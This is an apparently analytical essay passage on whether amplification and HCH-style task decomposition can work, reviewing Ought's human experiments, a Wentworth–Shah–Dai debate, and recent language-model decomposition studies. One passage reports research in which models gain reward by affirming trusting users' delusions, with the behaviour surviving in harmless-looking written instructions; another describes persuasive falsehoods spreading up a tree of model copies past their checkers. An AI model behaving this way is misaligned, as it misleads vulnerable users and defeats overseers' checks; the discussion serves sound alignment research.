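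One commenter thought people exaggerate the flashes of insight. An experienced mathematician could see Pell's equation in the puzzle within about a minute, then immediately think of continued fractions. Ramanujan is also famous for remarking from a hospital bed that 1729, the number of a visitor's taxi, is the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two different ways. Bruce Berndt, who proved all 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks, believes this was not a flash of insight, because Ramanujan had written the fact down before he came to Cambridge.

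The commenter attributes speed like Ramanujan's to the hundreds or thousands of hours that a mathematician spends in one area. This makes Ramanujan less mysterious but doesn't help amplification much, because a ten-minute worker won't have spent those hours unless they were already a number theorist. A number theorist could use that intuition within a single step, and a group of them could use it constantly. They would have trouble only when the problem required intuition about an area that none of them had studied.

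A second commenter considered a computer program that proves theorems the way Ramanujan did. HCH might work out how the program reasons and then reason in the same way, but this could take a great deal of computation. Christiano had assumed that HCH would need only a fixed multiple of the program's own computation. If the multiple is 10, understanding a program that runs for a million steps takes 10 million steps. If the computation needed grows with the square of the program's number of steps, it takes a trillion, and the commenter thought it might grow faster still. A more cautious HCH could refuse to use any program it can't understand within its computation limit. That would be safer, but HCH would have to do without the program's discoveries.

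Often, though, the group needs only to recognise a good answer. Consider a typical exercise from an advanced course in linear algebra: show that no linear operator $T$ on seven-dimensional space makes $T^2 + T + I$ nilpotent, meaning that applying it enough times turns every vector into zero. The solution uses the fact that in an odd number of dimensions some nonzero vector $v$ is only stretched by $T$, by a factor $\lambda$. Then

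$$(T^2 + T + I)v = (\lambda^2 + \lambda + 1)v = \left(\left(\lambda + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 + \tfrac{3}{4}\right)v.$$

The number in front of $v$ is at least $\tfrac{3}{4}$, so applying the operator repeatedly never turns $v$ into zero. A judge who doesn't know what an operator is can confirm that the two expressions in $\lambda$ are equal, and other judges can check the remaining steps. But thinking of $\lambda$ requires a student who has absorbed much of the course.

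This is a good reason to expect factored evaluation to go further than factored generation, but it is strongest for proofs, where every step has a definite answer. An expert or a trained model still needs tacit skill to supply the solution, and an obfuscated argument could still hide a flaw in it. Judging whether a new concept is worth pursuing may take nearly as much skill as inventing it.

### Recovering what experts learn from data

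Experts get much of their intuition from seeing thousands of cases. Christiano (2020), in *Learning the prior*, proposed a way to turn what such cases teach into text that people can read and use. Suppose that $D$ is a large collection of past questions $x$ with known answers $y$. The method searches for a text $Z$ of background material that makes the following score as high as possible:

$$\log \text{Prior}(Z) + \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \log P(y \mid x, Z).$$

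$\text{Prior}(Z)$ is how plausible a person finds the text $Z$ before seeing any data, and $P(y \mid x, Z)$ is the probability that a person who takes the text as true would assign to the right answer. Models learn to imitate both judgements, so a computer can score a great many texts. People then use the best text to answer new questions. The text can reflect billions of cases, even though no person has to think about more than one at a time.

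Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, explains the idea with photographs of dogs. Suppose every husky in the labelled photographs is standing on snow. A neural network may learn to call any picture with white pixels at the bottom a husky, and then fail on a husky standing on grass. Written instructions could identify huskies by the white pixels, or as large, fluffy dogs that look like wolves. Both descriptions fit the labelled photographs equally well, but people find the second far more plausible, so it gets the higher score.

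Enough data can outweigh the preference for sensible text. Suppose people find the description of the dog 1,000 times as plausible as the rule about snow. If the rule gave the right label a probability of 95% on each photograph and the description gave it 90%, the rule would have the higher score after about 130 photographs. The method therefore works best when the sensible explanation predicts the data about as well as the silly one, which a vague description may not do.

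Barnes expects dog breeds to be much harder to explain in words than to teach by showing examples. People who check a written list of features may also do worse than people who recognise a breed without thinking. Even if words can convey everything a vision model knows about images, the text would be extremely long and close to useless. Barnes gives the example of a blind person who has to identify a dog by doing calculations on one pixel after another. Christiano acknowledged a similar limit in the simple version of his method, whose answers wouldn't be as good as those of somebody who had spent years practising on the data.

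Christiano also suggested letting $Z$ grow to the size of a library and using amplification or debate to find the relevant passages. A person who reads 250 words a minute would need 400,000 ten-minute steps to read a billion words once, so the proposal would depend on that search working well. In later replies to comments on the post, he was less optimistic. He thought $Z$ might have to look a lot like a neural network's weights to compete with the network, in which case the proposal might only restate the original problem.

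Barnes also considers making $Z$ a neural network with notes on what its parts do. The blind person could then read that the detectors for pointed ears and a fluffy coat are active, and conclude that the animal is a husky. People can use this knowledge without being able to state it, much as a doctor uses a thermometer. But somebody has to make sure the notes are right, because a snow detector labelled "husky" would do equally well on the original photographs. It is also unclear whether any set of notes would let people understand everything a large network has learned.

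More recent experiments have measured how well written rules can replace learning in a network's weights, though none of them tests short-lived workers. In *GEPA* (2025), a language model reviews its own attempts at a task, describes what went wrong, and rewrites its instructions. Across six tasks, this method outperformed by 6% on average a standard form of reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights by trial and error, and it needed up to 35 times fewer attempts. So for some tasks, a page or so of written advice can help a model more than thousands of small weight changes that nobody can read.

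Biddulph and colleagues got a less favourable result with the same method in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*. They used three tasks in which a model could earn a higher reward by behaving badly, for instance by agreeing with trusting users' delusions while correcting sceptical users. In two of the three, no written instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. The researchers think some strategies may be inherently hard to put into words. But the gap narrowed when the model writing the instructions could study examples from a model trained by reinforcement learning, which suggests that some of the missing knowledge could be put into words, but the instruction-writing model hadn't found it.

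They also noticed that text can carry knowledge that its readers miss. In a few cases they had another model delete the instructions describing the bad behaviour, and some of the behaviour remained. Harmless-looking advice to use words such as "quantum" and "surveillance" still led the model to confirm users' delusions. So even when a skill is put into words, people who read them may not understand their effects. Workers who followed such advice would be in the position Yudkowsky feared, even though every rule was in plain English.

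## The argument that the results reflect tools and budgets

People who hold the tools-and-budgets reading can accept that experts know more than they can say. They think Ought's experiments would have gone badly anyway, because people who work for only ten minutes at a time spend most of that time reading what others have written. The catching-up model gives a rough idea of how much of the poor results this reading time could explain.

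### What short turns cost

In a hypothetical example, players spend eight minutes of every turn catching up. A problem that needs 45 minutes of useful work then takes a group about 61 minutes in thirty-minute turns and 225 minutes in ten-minute turns.

When turns are this short, small differences in the notes matter a great deal. If better notes cut catch-up time from eight minutes to five, the ten-minute group would need 90 minutes instead of 225. If worse notes raised it to nine, the group would need 450. This may partly explain why Relay's results were so uneven, with one chain finishing in half an hour and others making no progress.

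Notes also get longer as people add to them. Suppose the first player needs two minutes to read the problem, and every later player needs one minute more than the player before. With ten-minute turns, the players do 8, 7, 6 and so on down to 1 minute of useful work, which adds up to 36. The ninth player and everyone after that spend the whole turn reading, so the group never finishes a 45-minute problem. With thirty-minute turns, the second player finishes it, and the group could do up to 406 minutes of useful work, about eleven times as much, before the notes became too long to read in one turn.

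A group that hit this limit would look much like one that had run into tacit skill, since it would stall and then jump ahead once the turns were long enough. But this limit has a simple remedy. If every fourth player only rewrites the notes, so that the next player again needs two minutes to read them, each 40-minute cycle yields 21 minutes of useful work. The group finishes the 45-minute problem in under an hour and a half and can keep going indefinitely. One reader of Ought's account of Relay suggested giving some players this instruction, because players would otherwise try to make progress first and turn to the notes only when they got frustrated. The remedy works only if somebody can shorten the notes without losing what the next player needs, which is not always possible on the tacit-skill reading.

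Mosaic's overhead of at least twelvefold looks like a bigger obstacle, but a fixed factor of 12 would be tolerable. A question that takes one person ten minutes would take a group two hours. If copies of a model did ten minutes' worth of work for a cent, the answer would cost 12 cents. Christiano has pointed out that the inefficiency of the imaginary tree hardly affects the cost of each round of training. It mainly affects how many rounds the developers need. If each round doubles the size of the tree, making up for a factor of 12 takes

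$$\log_2 12 \approx 3.6,$$

or four extra rounds.

An overhead that multiplies at every level is a different matter. Over five levels, a factor of 12 becomes $12^5 = 248{,}832$, and the ten-minute question takes about 41,000 hours, or 20 years of one person's working time. Over ten levels, the answer that cost 12 cents would cost more than $600 million. More levels might not even help. If every worker consults $q$ helpers and each level multiplies the overhead by $k$, the useful work done by a tree of $n$ levels grows roughly as

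$$\left(\frac{q}{k}\right)^n.$$

With two helpers, each new level cuts the group's useful work to a sixth of what it was if overhead is a factor of 12, but increases it by 60% if overhead is 25%, as in the crowd programming study.

Mosaic's figure is for whole trees, so we can't tell from it how the overhead grows with depth. If the trees had three levels and each level contributed equally, the overhead grew by a factor of about 2.3 per level. Workers who consulted three helpers each would then still gain a little from every new level. Ought could have measured the growth by comparing shallow trees with deep ones. Distillation is supposed to keep the overhead from multiplying, but it works only as long as the model can reproduce the group's answers.

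### Which failures better tools could fix

The cost model treats every failure as a shortage of time, but the experiments failed in several ways.

| What went wrong | Where | Possible remedy | Evidence for the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager couldn't hand out the tasks | Mosaic | Automatic scheduling | It worked |
| Groups ran out of time | Relay, Mosaic, album reviews | More hours or cheaper workers | None |
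| Newcomers pushed ahead instead of helping the next player | Relay | Practice in fixed teams | Players improved after several turns |
| Old bugs survived | Relay | Tests on small cases | Some players found tests helpful |
| People lacked common rules for using their time | Mosaic | Practice and agreed rules | People proposed rules but didn't follow them consistently |
| Critics couldn't point out missing evidence | Film reviews | Let critics make their own claims | None |
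| Experts chose unclear claims or argued for them badly | Film reviews | Have others check the claims and arguments | None |
| Good ways to question the experts didn't emerge | Album reviews | Concentrated work by a few people | Early strategies were insufficient |
| Evidence made sense only as a whole | Film reviews | Longer excerpts or deeper trees | None |
| Nobody could find the flaw in a large argument | Physics debates | Accept only robust arguments | Proofs, which leave out fragile arguments |

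Better tools, practice or money would probably fix the first seven problems in the table. But Mosaic's scheduler is the only remedy listed that clearly solved its problem in use. For most of the other problems, the tools-and-budgets argument relies on fixes that sound sensible but that nobody tried.

The film reviews allow a rough estimate of how much such fixes might help. Ought (2020) listed causes for 11 of the 12 true claims that judges wrongly rejected. In five cases, the only causes were mistakes in choosing the claim or building the argument, which a second person might have caught. Another five combined such a mistake with indirect evidence. Judges had accepted 12 of the 24 true claims. If careful checking had fixed only the first five cases, they would have accepted 17 (71%), and if it had fixed all ten, 22 (92%). On the tools-and-budgets reading, a better argument would have got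 most of the five mixed cases accepted, while on the tacit-skill reading, the expert made mistakes in them because no small argument could capture the evidence.

Judges accepted claims marked as false in nine cases. In eight of them, Ought thought that individual steps were too complex, and one of its remedies was to use smaller steps in larger trees. That would lead judges to reject more true claims unless the smaller steps were much easier to judge. In three of the nine cases, the claim might not have been false, so the judges may have been right to accept it.

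The last three failures in the table are harder to blame on tools. Ought believed that a background in probability and logic helped people invent good strategies for questioning experts. Such a background is a kind of practice, but it takes much longer to acquire than one short turn allows. Longer excerpts would accommodate evidence that fills a paragraph, but wouldn't help with evidence that takes years to absorb. Cheaper workers don't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments.

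But software can save people from repeating work. Ought describes a prototype called Affable that records what a person does in a given situation and repeats it when the same situation comes up. The programmer Derek Elkins used it to work out, in small steps, the values of two short expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language. Affable could then evaluate every other expression without his help. To offset a twelvefold overhead, 11 of every 12 steps would have to be repeats. That is plausible in arithmetic, where the same few operations keep coming up, but two film reviews rarely raise exactly the same question. Reusing work on questions that are merely similar requires a model that can generalise.

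The lambda calculus can express any computation, so people answering small questions can in principle carry out any program. Ought concluded from this in 2018 that if a group can't solve a problem that some program could solve, it is because workers who each have only a short time couldn't come up with the program. Better tools clearly help people carry out a good division of a problem, but the experiments give much less reason to think that tools help people find one.

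### Whether firms are a fair comparison

Wentworth argued in 2022 that ordinary firms had already shown that people divide problems badly, so nobody needed Ought's experiments to see it. When a business owner hires a lawyer to write a contract, the owner knows what it should achieve and the lawyer knows the law, but neither knows both. He expects that an owner who also knew contract law would usually write a much better contract than the two of them together. He had seen the same thing at technology companies, where a product designer who could program and knew the code did far better than a designer and an engineer working together.

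These people work together for weeks or months, so if even they divide problems badly, workers with ten minutes should do worse. But the examples mainly involve two people who each know something the other doesn't. One commenter replied that the difficulty is communication between two human brains. A single model can know both contract law and programming, so its copies would not have this problem, although they would still have to find out what the owner wants.

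Wentworth accepts that some work divides well, such as production lines and competitive markets for interchangeable products, and he is more hopeful about mathematics than about anything that involves the outside world. But he objects that making AI safe this way requires people to divide nearly every subproblem, and a single one they can't divide may ruin the result. If a project has 50 essential subproblems and people can divide each with 98% probability, they can divide all of them only 36% of the time.

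Another commenter pointed to companies backed by the startup investor Y Combinator. When these companies are sold or go public, their value rises roughly in proportion to their number of employees, and almost all those worth more than $100 million have over 100 employees. Wentworth answered that success leads companies to hire, and that Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. He also noted that 100 people can always match one person by letting one of them do the whole job, so the test is whether they can succeed when nobody does a large share of it.

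A third commenter's rough guess, based on a handful of mostly programming projects, was that a team's output grows with the square root of its size. A hundred people would then achieve ten times as much as one person, an overhead factor of 10, and a million would achieve a thousand times as much. That would be a terrible use of money if each worker needed a salary, but it might be reasonable with copies of a model that are cheap to run. The people on those projects stayed on them, though, so the guess may not hold for people who leave after ten minutes.

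Wentworth also passed on a Relay player's account that was less favorable than Ought's own. According to the player, people spent their turns catching up and repeated each other's work until somebody, supposedly often the same person, ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in a single turn. If the chains succeeded this way, even the four solved problems are not evidence that dividing the work helped. But Wentworth had the account second-hand, and it doesn't fit Prize Strings, where three players quickly built on each other's work.

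### Copies of one model

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, gave several reasons why copies of one model would do better than a bureaucracy. The first was that people in bureaucracies often don't share the aims the organisation is supposed to serve. Wentworth thought that most bureaucrats are decent people who are honestly trying to help, and that a model trained to imitate people would inherit whatever makes human organisations work badly. Shah had in mind a model that tries only to do its task and doesn't want the other things people want. He admitted that training such a model is the hard part.

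Shah's best argument is that the developers of a model could set up far more sophisticated systems for sharing work than any firm could, because they have to teach the system only once. If teaching it to one person takes 100 hours, a firm with 1,000 employees has to spend 100,000 hours. The developers spend 100 hours, and every copy of the model knows the system. Shah thought that Relay's players could have done much better with a system agreed in advance. Wentworth accepted this argument, but said that if so much depends on preparation, the proposals should give it more attention, and testing it on people should be a high priority.

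Shah also expected size to matter. If each worker asks two subquestions, 100 rounds of amplification and distillation approximate a group of $2^{100}$ workers, or about $10^{30}$, which could use methods that no human organisation can. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that anybody can defend any proposal by saying things might change at a large enough scale. Shah agreed that size is a reason for optimism only if each larger group does at least slightly better than the one before. The crowd programming study suggests that this can happen with seven people, but nobody has tested it over many levels.

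Finally, Shah noted that governments and the public impose rules on large organisations that small teams can ignore. One reply was that making every worker's reasoning transparent may be one of these rules. Shah was unsure, but he expected developers to think much harder about their feedback to a model than outsiders think about the rules they impose on a bureaucracy.

Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, expanded on the point about shared interests. Economists explain many inefficiencies of firms and markets by assuming that people want different things. Without that assumption, most of the inefficiencies disappear from their models, and it is hard to explain why large hierarchical firms exist when everybody could work as an independent contractor. Dai also pointed out that firms have to limit how many people they employ, whereas HCH can use any number of coordinators. He was sceptical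 of HCH for several reasons, but he thought that Wentworth had not explained why the problems of human firms would remain when everybody shares a goal and labour is free.

Wentworth's answer was credit assignment, the problem of working out which contributions helped and which did harm. If an answer depends on 40 subanswers and is wrong, someone has to find which of the 40 was responsible, and good intentions aren't enough to identify it. Wentworth had worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal and didn't try to claim undue credit, and they still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

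Another participant in the discussion gave an example from a shared house during the pandemic. The residents trusted each other to be honest about their risks, but still spent hours every week negotiating what each of them could do. They then set a price of one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus, and most of the negotiation stopped. The residents already had goodwill, but before the price they had no easy way to tell each other how much risk a walk with a friend would create for the rest of the house.

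Dai accepted that finding out such things takes a lot of work, but replied that this may not be a serious problem when labour is free. The example partly supports him, since a simple rule largely solved the problem, so credit assignment may be partly a matter of tools. But the residents knew how to measure the risk of infection. A group deciding whether to spend another hundred hours on a vague hunch has nothing comparable to measure, and more labour helps only if somebody in the group can recognise good work.

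### Messages that spread because they are persuasive

Wentworth's other answer applies whatever anybody's motives or the price of labour. A worker low in the tree ignores the question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, with an argument attached. If the argument is persuasive, the worker above passes the message on, whether or not it is true. A large tree produces a vast number of such messages, and the most persuasive ones reach the top. Wentworth compares this to a market, where some practices spread even though nobody intends them to.

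A small calculation shows when this becomes dangerous. Suppose each worker consults $q$ helpers, a fraction $e$ of the workers at the bottom of an $n$-level tree produce a persuasive falsehood, and each worker above passes it on with probability $p$. The average number that reach the top is

$$e\,(qp)^n.$$

With three helpers per worker, 20 levels and one falsehood per 1,000 workers, almost no falsehoods reach the top if each worker has a 30% chance of passing one on, but about three do if the chance is 50%. The threshold is $qp = 1$, where $q$ is the number of helpers per worker and $p$ is the chance of passing a falsehood on. With three helpers, each worker therefore has to stop more than two thirds of the falsehoods, and with more helpers, a larger share.

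Shah and Dai argue that copies of one model have an advantage over people because they are all alike, but here that similarity is a weakness. In a firm, a sceptical colleague may question a claim that impresses one manager. If a message exploits a mistake in how a model reasons, it will probably persuade every copy that sees it, so that $p$ is close to 1. Ensembling doesn't help much then, because the extra judges make the same mistake.

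Experiments would let workers check messages against the world, and Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic about a group that could run them. He also wasn't confident that persuasive falsehoods would defeat a group of copies of himself, because the copies would be looking out for such falsehoods. But he distrusted this thought, since most people probably believe an organisation made up of copies of themselves would avoid the usual failures, and he expected most of them to be wrong.

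Shah thought that many copies of himself would do much better than he could alone, as long as they had time to learn and adapt a way of working together. Wentworth thought that a small team of his own copies would also do far better than he does, but that a large number would refuse to work as a bureaucracy and would instead organise themselves into small teams with forums and prizes. Both think that copies can help each other, but they disagree about a large tree of workers who each see little of the whole. No firm has tried such a tree either.

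### How much the results should change anyone's mind

Shah predicted Relay's difficulties before anybody played it. Shlegeris had suggested a problem about cubes whose digits can be rearranged to make other cubes, which he thought he could probably solve alone in five hours. Shah guessed that ten-minute turns would make the work more than 50 times slower, so the problem would take over 250 hours, or 1,500 players. In the catching-up model, a 50-fold slowdown leaves each player 12 seconds for useful work. Shah suspected that the group would never finish unless some player was expert enough to solve the whole problem in one turn. He thought a 45-minute problem was much more feasible, and said in 2022 that he would have been considerably more optimistic about half-hour turns.

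Wentworth also expected failure. In the summer of 2019 he asked Christiano what the fallback plan was for when Ought's experiments inevitably failed, and Christiano said he would return to more foundational research. Ought had already published Relay's four solutions out of 40 by then, so Wentworth's forecast covered only the later experiments. Still, both an optimist and a pessimist about amplification expected such experiments to go badly, so bad results do little to show which of them is right.

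Suppose someone starts with even odds on the two readings, and thinks that an experiment like Relay would fail with probability 0.95 if the tacit-skill reading is right and 0.90 if the tools-and-budgets reading is right. After a failure, the probability of the tacit-skill reading should be

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.90} \approx 0.51.$$

Raising it to 75% would take about 20 independent failures of this kind. A success would have been more informative, lowering it to 33%. This makes it reasonable to run an experiment that will probably fail, and Shah recalled that Ought had deliberately looked for hard cases.

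The 0.90 chance of failure is open to dispute, but a high figure seems right for Relay, given an average of 70 minutes per problem and players who mostly had little practice. Someone who thinks that a simple problem and willing programmers should have been enough might put it at 0.60, and the same failure would then raise the probability of the tacit-skill reading to 61%.

Ought's later remarks also suggest that the failures are weak evidence against the method. In an August 2022 *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session, its staff said that choosing a suitable task had been about as hard as choosing a way to divide it. They had considered essays, SAT questions, film reviews and forecasts. When an experiment failed, they found it hard to tell whether the method didn't work or a simpler task would have been a better test. Their findings seemed "brittle" and depended heavily on assumptions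 about the task.

This uncertainty weakens even a well-designed experiment. Suppose that a failure would be quite informative on a suitable task, with a probability of 0.95 on the tacit-skill reading and only 0.30 on the other. Now suppose there is an 80% chance that the task is unsuitable and the group fails whichever reading is right. The overall probabilities of failure are

$$0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.95 = 0.99 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.30 = 0.86,$$

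and a failure raises the tacit-skill reading from 50% to only about 54%.

The same reasoning can explain away any failure. If a group does badly, someone can blame clumsy software, a lack of practice or the wrong task, and can do so again after the next experiment. Wentworth suspected that newer versions of HCH and debate mostly added complications until they no longer obviously resembled something that already fails in practice, though he admitted that this was probably too harsh. But the tools-and-budgets reading went a long time without a serious test. More sessions could have tested Ought's prediction that its participants would learn to solve SAT questions reliably, but Ought's October 2019 update reports no such test.

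To avoid this charge, supporters would have to say beforehand which results would count against them. The catching-up model suggests one test, in which a trained team works on 45-minute problems in turns of 10 and 30 minutes while similar people solve the same problems alone. If the ten-minute turns took five times as long as working alone and the thirty-minute turns took about 1.4 times as long, a fixed eight minutes of reading notes per turn would explain the results well. If the thirty-minute turns also took five times as long, the players would be spending 24 minutes of each turn catching up, and it would be hard to blame the length of the turn.

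## Experiments that put language models in the place of people

Using language models removes most of the obstacles that, on the tools-and-budgets reading, explain Ought's results. A model reads a page of notes in seconds, costs a fraction of a cent to run, and follows the same rules in every copy. If that reading is right, groups of models should do much better than Ought's groups of people did. They should also beat a single copy of the model given as much computing power as the whole group.

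The early attempts were too limited to show this. Christiano and colleagues' toy problems needed a hand-written program to split them. Ought tried GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on complex questions about facts from the web, and got about 30% of them right. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu and colleagues (2021) had a version of GPT-3 summarise short passages of a book and then summarise the summaries. The results were as good as human-written summaries for about 5% of books. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert and colleagues (2023) improved question-answering programs by finding the step that failed and dividing it further. On one task, describing the placebo used in a medical trial, accuracy rose from 25% to 65%. People decided how to split the work in both the book and medical experiments.

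### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, divided a task about as far as possible. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg to hold disks temporarily. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of $D$ disks takes at least $2^D - 1$ moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. Language models that write out the whole solution at once can usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, which takes up to 63 moves, but fail almost every time on much taller stacks.

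In the new system, each call to a model made a single move. The model received a general strategy, the current position and the previous move, but no other history. It returned its move and the new position for the next call. In Relay, reading other people's notes could take up a whole turn, but here a line or two of text held everything the next call needed.

A model that is right 99% of the time still makes a mistake about once in 100 moves. Meyerson and colleagues therefore used ensembling. For every move, the program kept asking fresh copies until one answer was $k$ votes ahead of every other. If each copy is right with probability $p$, the copies err independently, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

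$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

With $p = 0.99$ and a required lead of four votes, the wrong answer wins about once in 96 million moves. The chance of getting through the entire puzzle is then

$$\left(1 + \left(\frac{0.01}{0.99}\right)^4\right)^{-1{,}048{,}575} \approx 0.989.$$

A lead of three votes would give only a 34% chance of solving the puzzle without an error, and a lead of two practically none. Each vote added to the required lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times rarer, so high reliability takes few extra calls. A lead of four takes an average of 4.1 calls per move, and a lead of six would be enough for a billion moves. The actual run used GPT-4.1-mini, which made roughly one mistake per thousand moves, so a lead of three was enough. The system solved the puzzle without an error.

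Short steps helped here, whereas they took up most of the time of Ought's participants. When a call makes several moves, copies can agree only if they get the whole sequence right. If each move has a 99% chance of being right, a call that makes 100 moves gets them all right 37% of the time. According to Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the total cost rises by a factor of 2.7 with 100 moves per call and by a factor of about 23,000 with 1,000. The formula leaves out the cost of rereading the instructions for every call. This omission favours short steps, but the cost is small in this puzzle.

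Relay's longest chain probably failed because 41 people overlooked one line of code. Ensembling handles such mistakes well when they are random, and copies of a model are cheap enough to make it affordable, as the tools-and-budgets reading predicts. But Meyerson and colleagues, rather than the models, decided how to divide the puzzle. They made each step one move and put a complete strategy in every prompt. They distinguish insight, or having an idea about how to solve a problem, from execution, and deliberately tested only execution. The strategy was the one that models themselves most often suggest, so the insight they left untested wasn't difficult.

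In a preliminary experiment, some copies of a language model proposed ways to split a task in two, and others voted on the proposals. The results were promising for multiplying large numbers, a problem that children learn at school to break into smaller ones. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems have no such breakdown, or have one that would take too much computation to find.

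### When every copy makes the same mistake

The 99% figure assumes that copies make independent mistakes. Meyerson and colleagues discarded very long or badly formatted replies because these were often signs of confusion, and the same move could confuse several copies. In two test runs on the same 10,000 moves, the model never got the same move wrong twice. Even so, one move in the full puzzle needed 18 rounds of voting.

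In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found a puzzle where this matters much more. In Checkers Jumping, the player swaps two rows of pieces by sliding them and jumping them over each other. With 13 pieces on each side, the solution has only 195 moves, and the models again had the full strategy in their prompts. They got most moves right nearly every time, but in a few positions OpenAI's o4-mini chose the wrong move more than half the time. Voting makes such a mistake more likely. If each copy is right 40% of the time, the voting formula gives the right answer a 16% chance of winning when the required lead is four votes and a 2% chance when it is ten.

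With 11 pieces on each side, o4-mini solved 14% of puzzles without voting and 76% with it. With 13, it solved none with or without voting. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, used voting and solved every puzzle with 14 pieces on each side, none with 15 and 96% with 16. Success evidently depended on whether a puzzle contained a position that the model misjudged, rather than on the number of moves.

To fix this, Pushkin and Abbé lengthened the step when copies disagreed about a move. Each copy then planned eight moves ahead, which often exposed a bad first move, and the program also counted plans made from the previous position. This raised o4-mini's success rate with 13 pieces from zero to 76%. But the longer step is used only if at least one copy disagrees. If the model makes a particular mistake 95% of the time, all 13 initial votes would agree on it in about half of cases, and it would go uncorrected.

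Different models tended to make mistakes in different positions, so a mixed group might do better than identical copies. That weakens the claim that copies of one model make ideal colleagues. The mistakes don't support the tacit-skill reading, because a written rule gives the right move in every position and the models failed to apply it.

### When the model chooses the division

A system that decides for itself how to split a task is a better test of amplification. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes such a system for tasks with more text than a model can handle well. The program stores the text outside the model and at first gives the model only the text's length and opening. The model then writes code to look at parts of the text, send pieces to helper models with questions, and combine the answers. If more levels of recursion are allowed, the helpers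 can do the same.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 as the main model and the cheaper GPT-5-mini as the helper. CodeQA has questions about large collections of program code, and the answers to BrowseComp-Plus questions are scattered over several of 1,000 documents. In OOLONG, the model has to classify nearly every line of a long text and add up the results, while OOLONG-Pairs has questions about pairs of entries. The table gives scores out of 100.

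| Task | GPT-5 alone | Code but no helpers | One level of helpers | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| OOLONG | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |

On the first two tasks, most of the gain came from storing the text outside the model and searching it with code. GPT-5 alone scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents were at least 20 times too long for it. The last two rows are better evidence for division, because GPT-5 could read the whole text at once and still did badly. On OOLONG-Pairs, each new level of helpers raised the score, which is the pattern amplification depends on. However, the task has only 20 questions, so part of the rise may be due to chance.

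The extra cost was modest. A question in OOLONG-Pairs cost an average of $0.16 with GPT-5 alone and $0.39 with three levels of helpers. Another system that could call helpers, but loaded the text directly into the main model, cost $1.11 and scored only 28.4, so higher spending alone does not explain the gain.

With a weaker main model, Qwen3-Coder, the score on OOLONG fell from 48.0 with one level to 26.0 with two and 32.0 with three. The model often made mistakes in the code it wrote, and helpers that wrote their own code made the same kind of mistakes at lower levels. As in the calculation about overhead in deep trees, a new level helps only if it does more good than harm.

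Models can read far more answers than people can before combining them. A person who spends five minutes of a ten-minute step reading can get through about ten answers of 125 words. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) gives the corresponding limit for a model as $W/m$, where $W$ is the number of tokens (pieces of text, usually shorter than a word) it can read at once and $m$ is the number of tokens in an answer. GPT-5 can read 272,000 tokens, or 272 answers of 1,000 tokens each. Two levels of combining could in principle bring together the work of about 74,000 helpers if the model used all of that text well, but the OOLONG results give reason to doubt that it would.

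Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the choice of division matters, using LongCoT-mini, a set of problems made of many interdependent parts. GPT-5.2 alone solved 38.7% of the problems. When it could write code and choose how to divide the problems, it solved 50.6%. It solved 65.6% when the researchers also gave it hints about how to divide them.

The effect was much larger in some subjects than on average. In mathematics, GPT-5.2 solved 26.0% of problems alone, 5.6% with its own divisions and 32.0% with hints. In computer science, the figures were 40.4%, 11.0% and 46.0%. The model could evidently solve the pieces, but in these subjects it divided the problems so badly that it did better without dividing them. In logic and chess, division worked well even without hints. The problems came with parts, so a good division certainly existed, but there may be no one who can write hints for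 a problem nobody has solved.

However, models can get better at dividing work with examples and practice, which fits the tools-and-budgets reading. One worked example in the instructions made GPT-5 better at OOLONG, even when the example was about an unrelated task. Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on 1,000 selected recordings of a much larger model dividing up work. After training, its scores rose by a median of 28% on four tasks unlike those in the recordings, and it worked more than three times as fast.

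That is roughly one round of distillation, but the recordings came from a larger model. In iterated amplification, they would have to come from a group of copies of the small model. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies models trained for a stricter kind of division, close to Mosaic's, in which a helper sees only its own subproblem and returns only the answer.

### Which tasks suit a team

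In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams on a wider range of work. An agent here is a model that can use tools, such as a search engine, and react to the results. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of model, task and team. The team design closest to amplification had a manager agent that gave out subtasks and checked the results. In the other designs, the agents worked without communicating, discussed the task as equals, or worked under a manager but could also talk to each other.

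| Task | One agent | Manager and workers | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| Research on the web | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1% |
| Jobs on a computer's command line | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6% |

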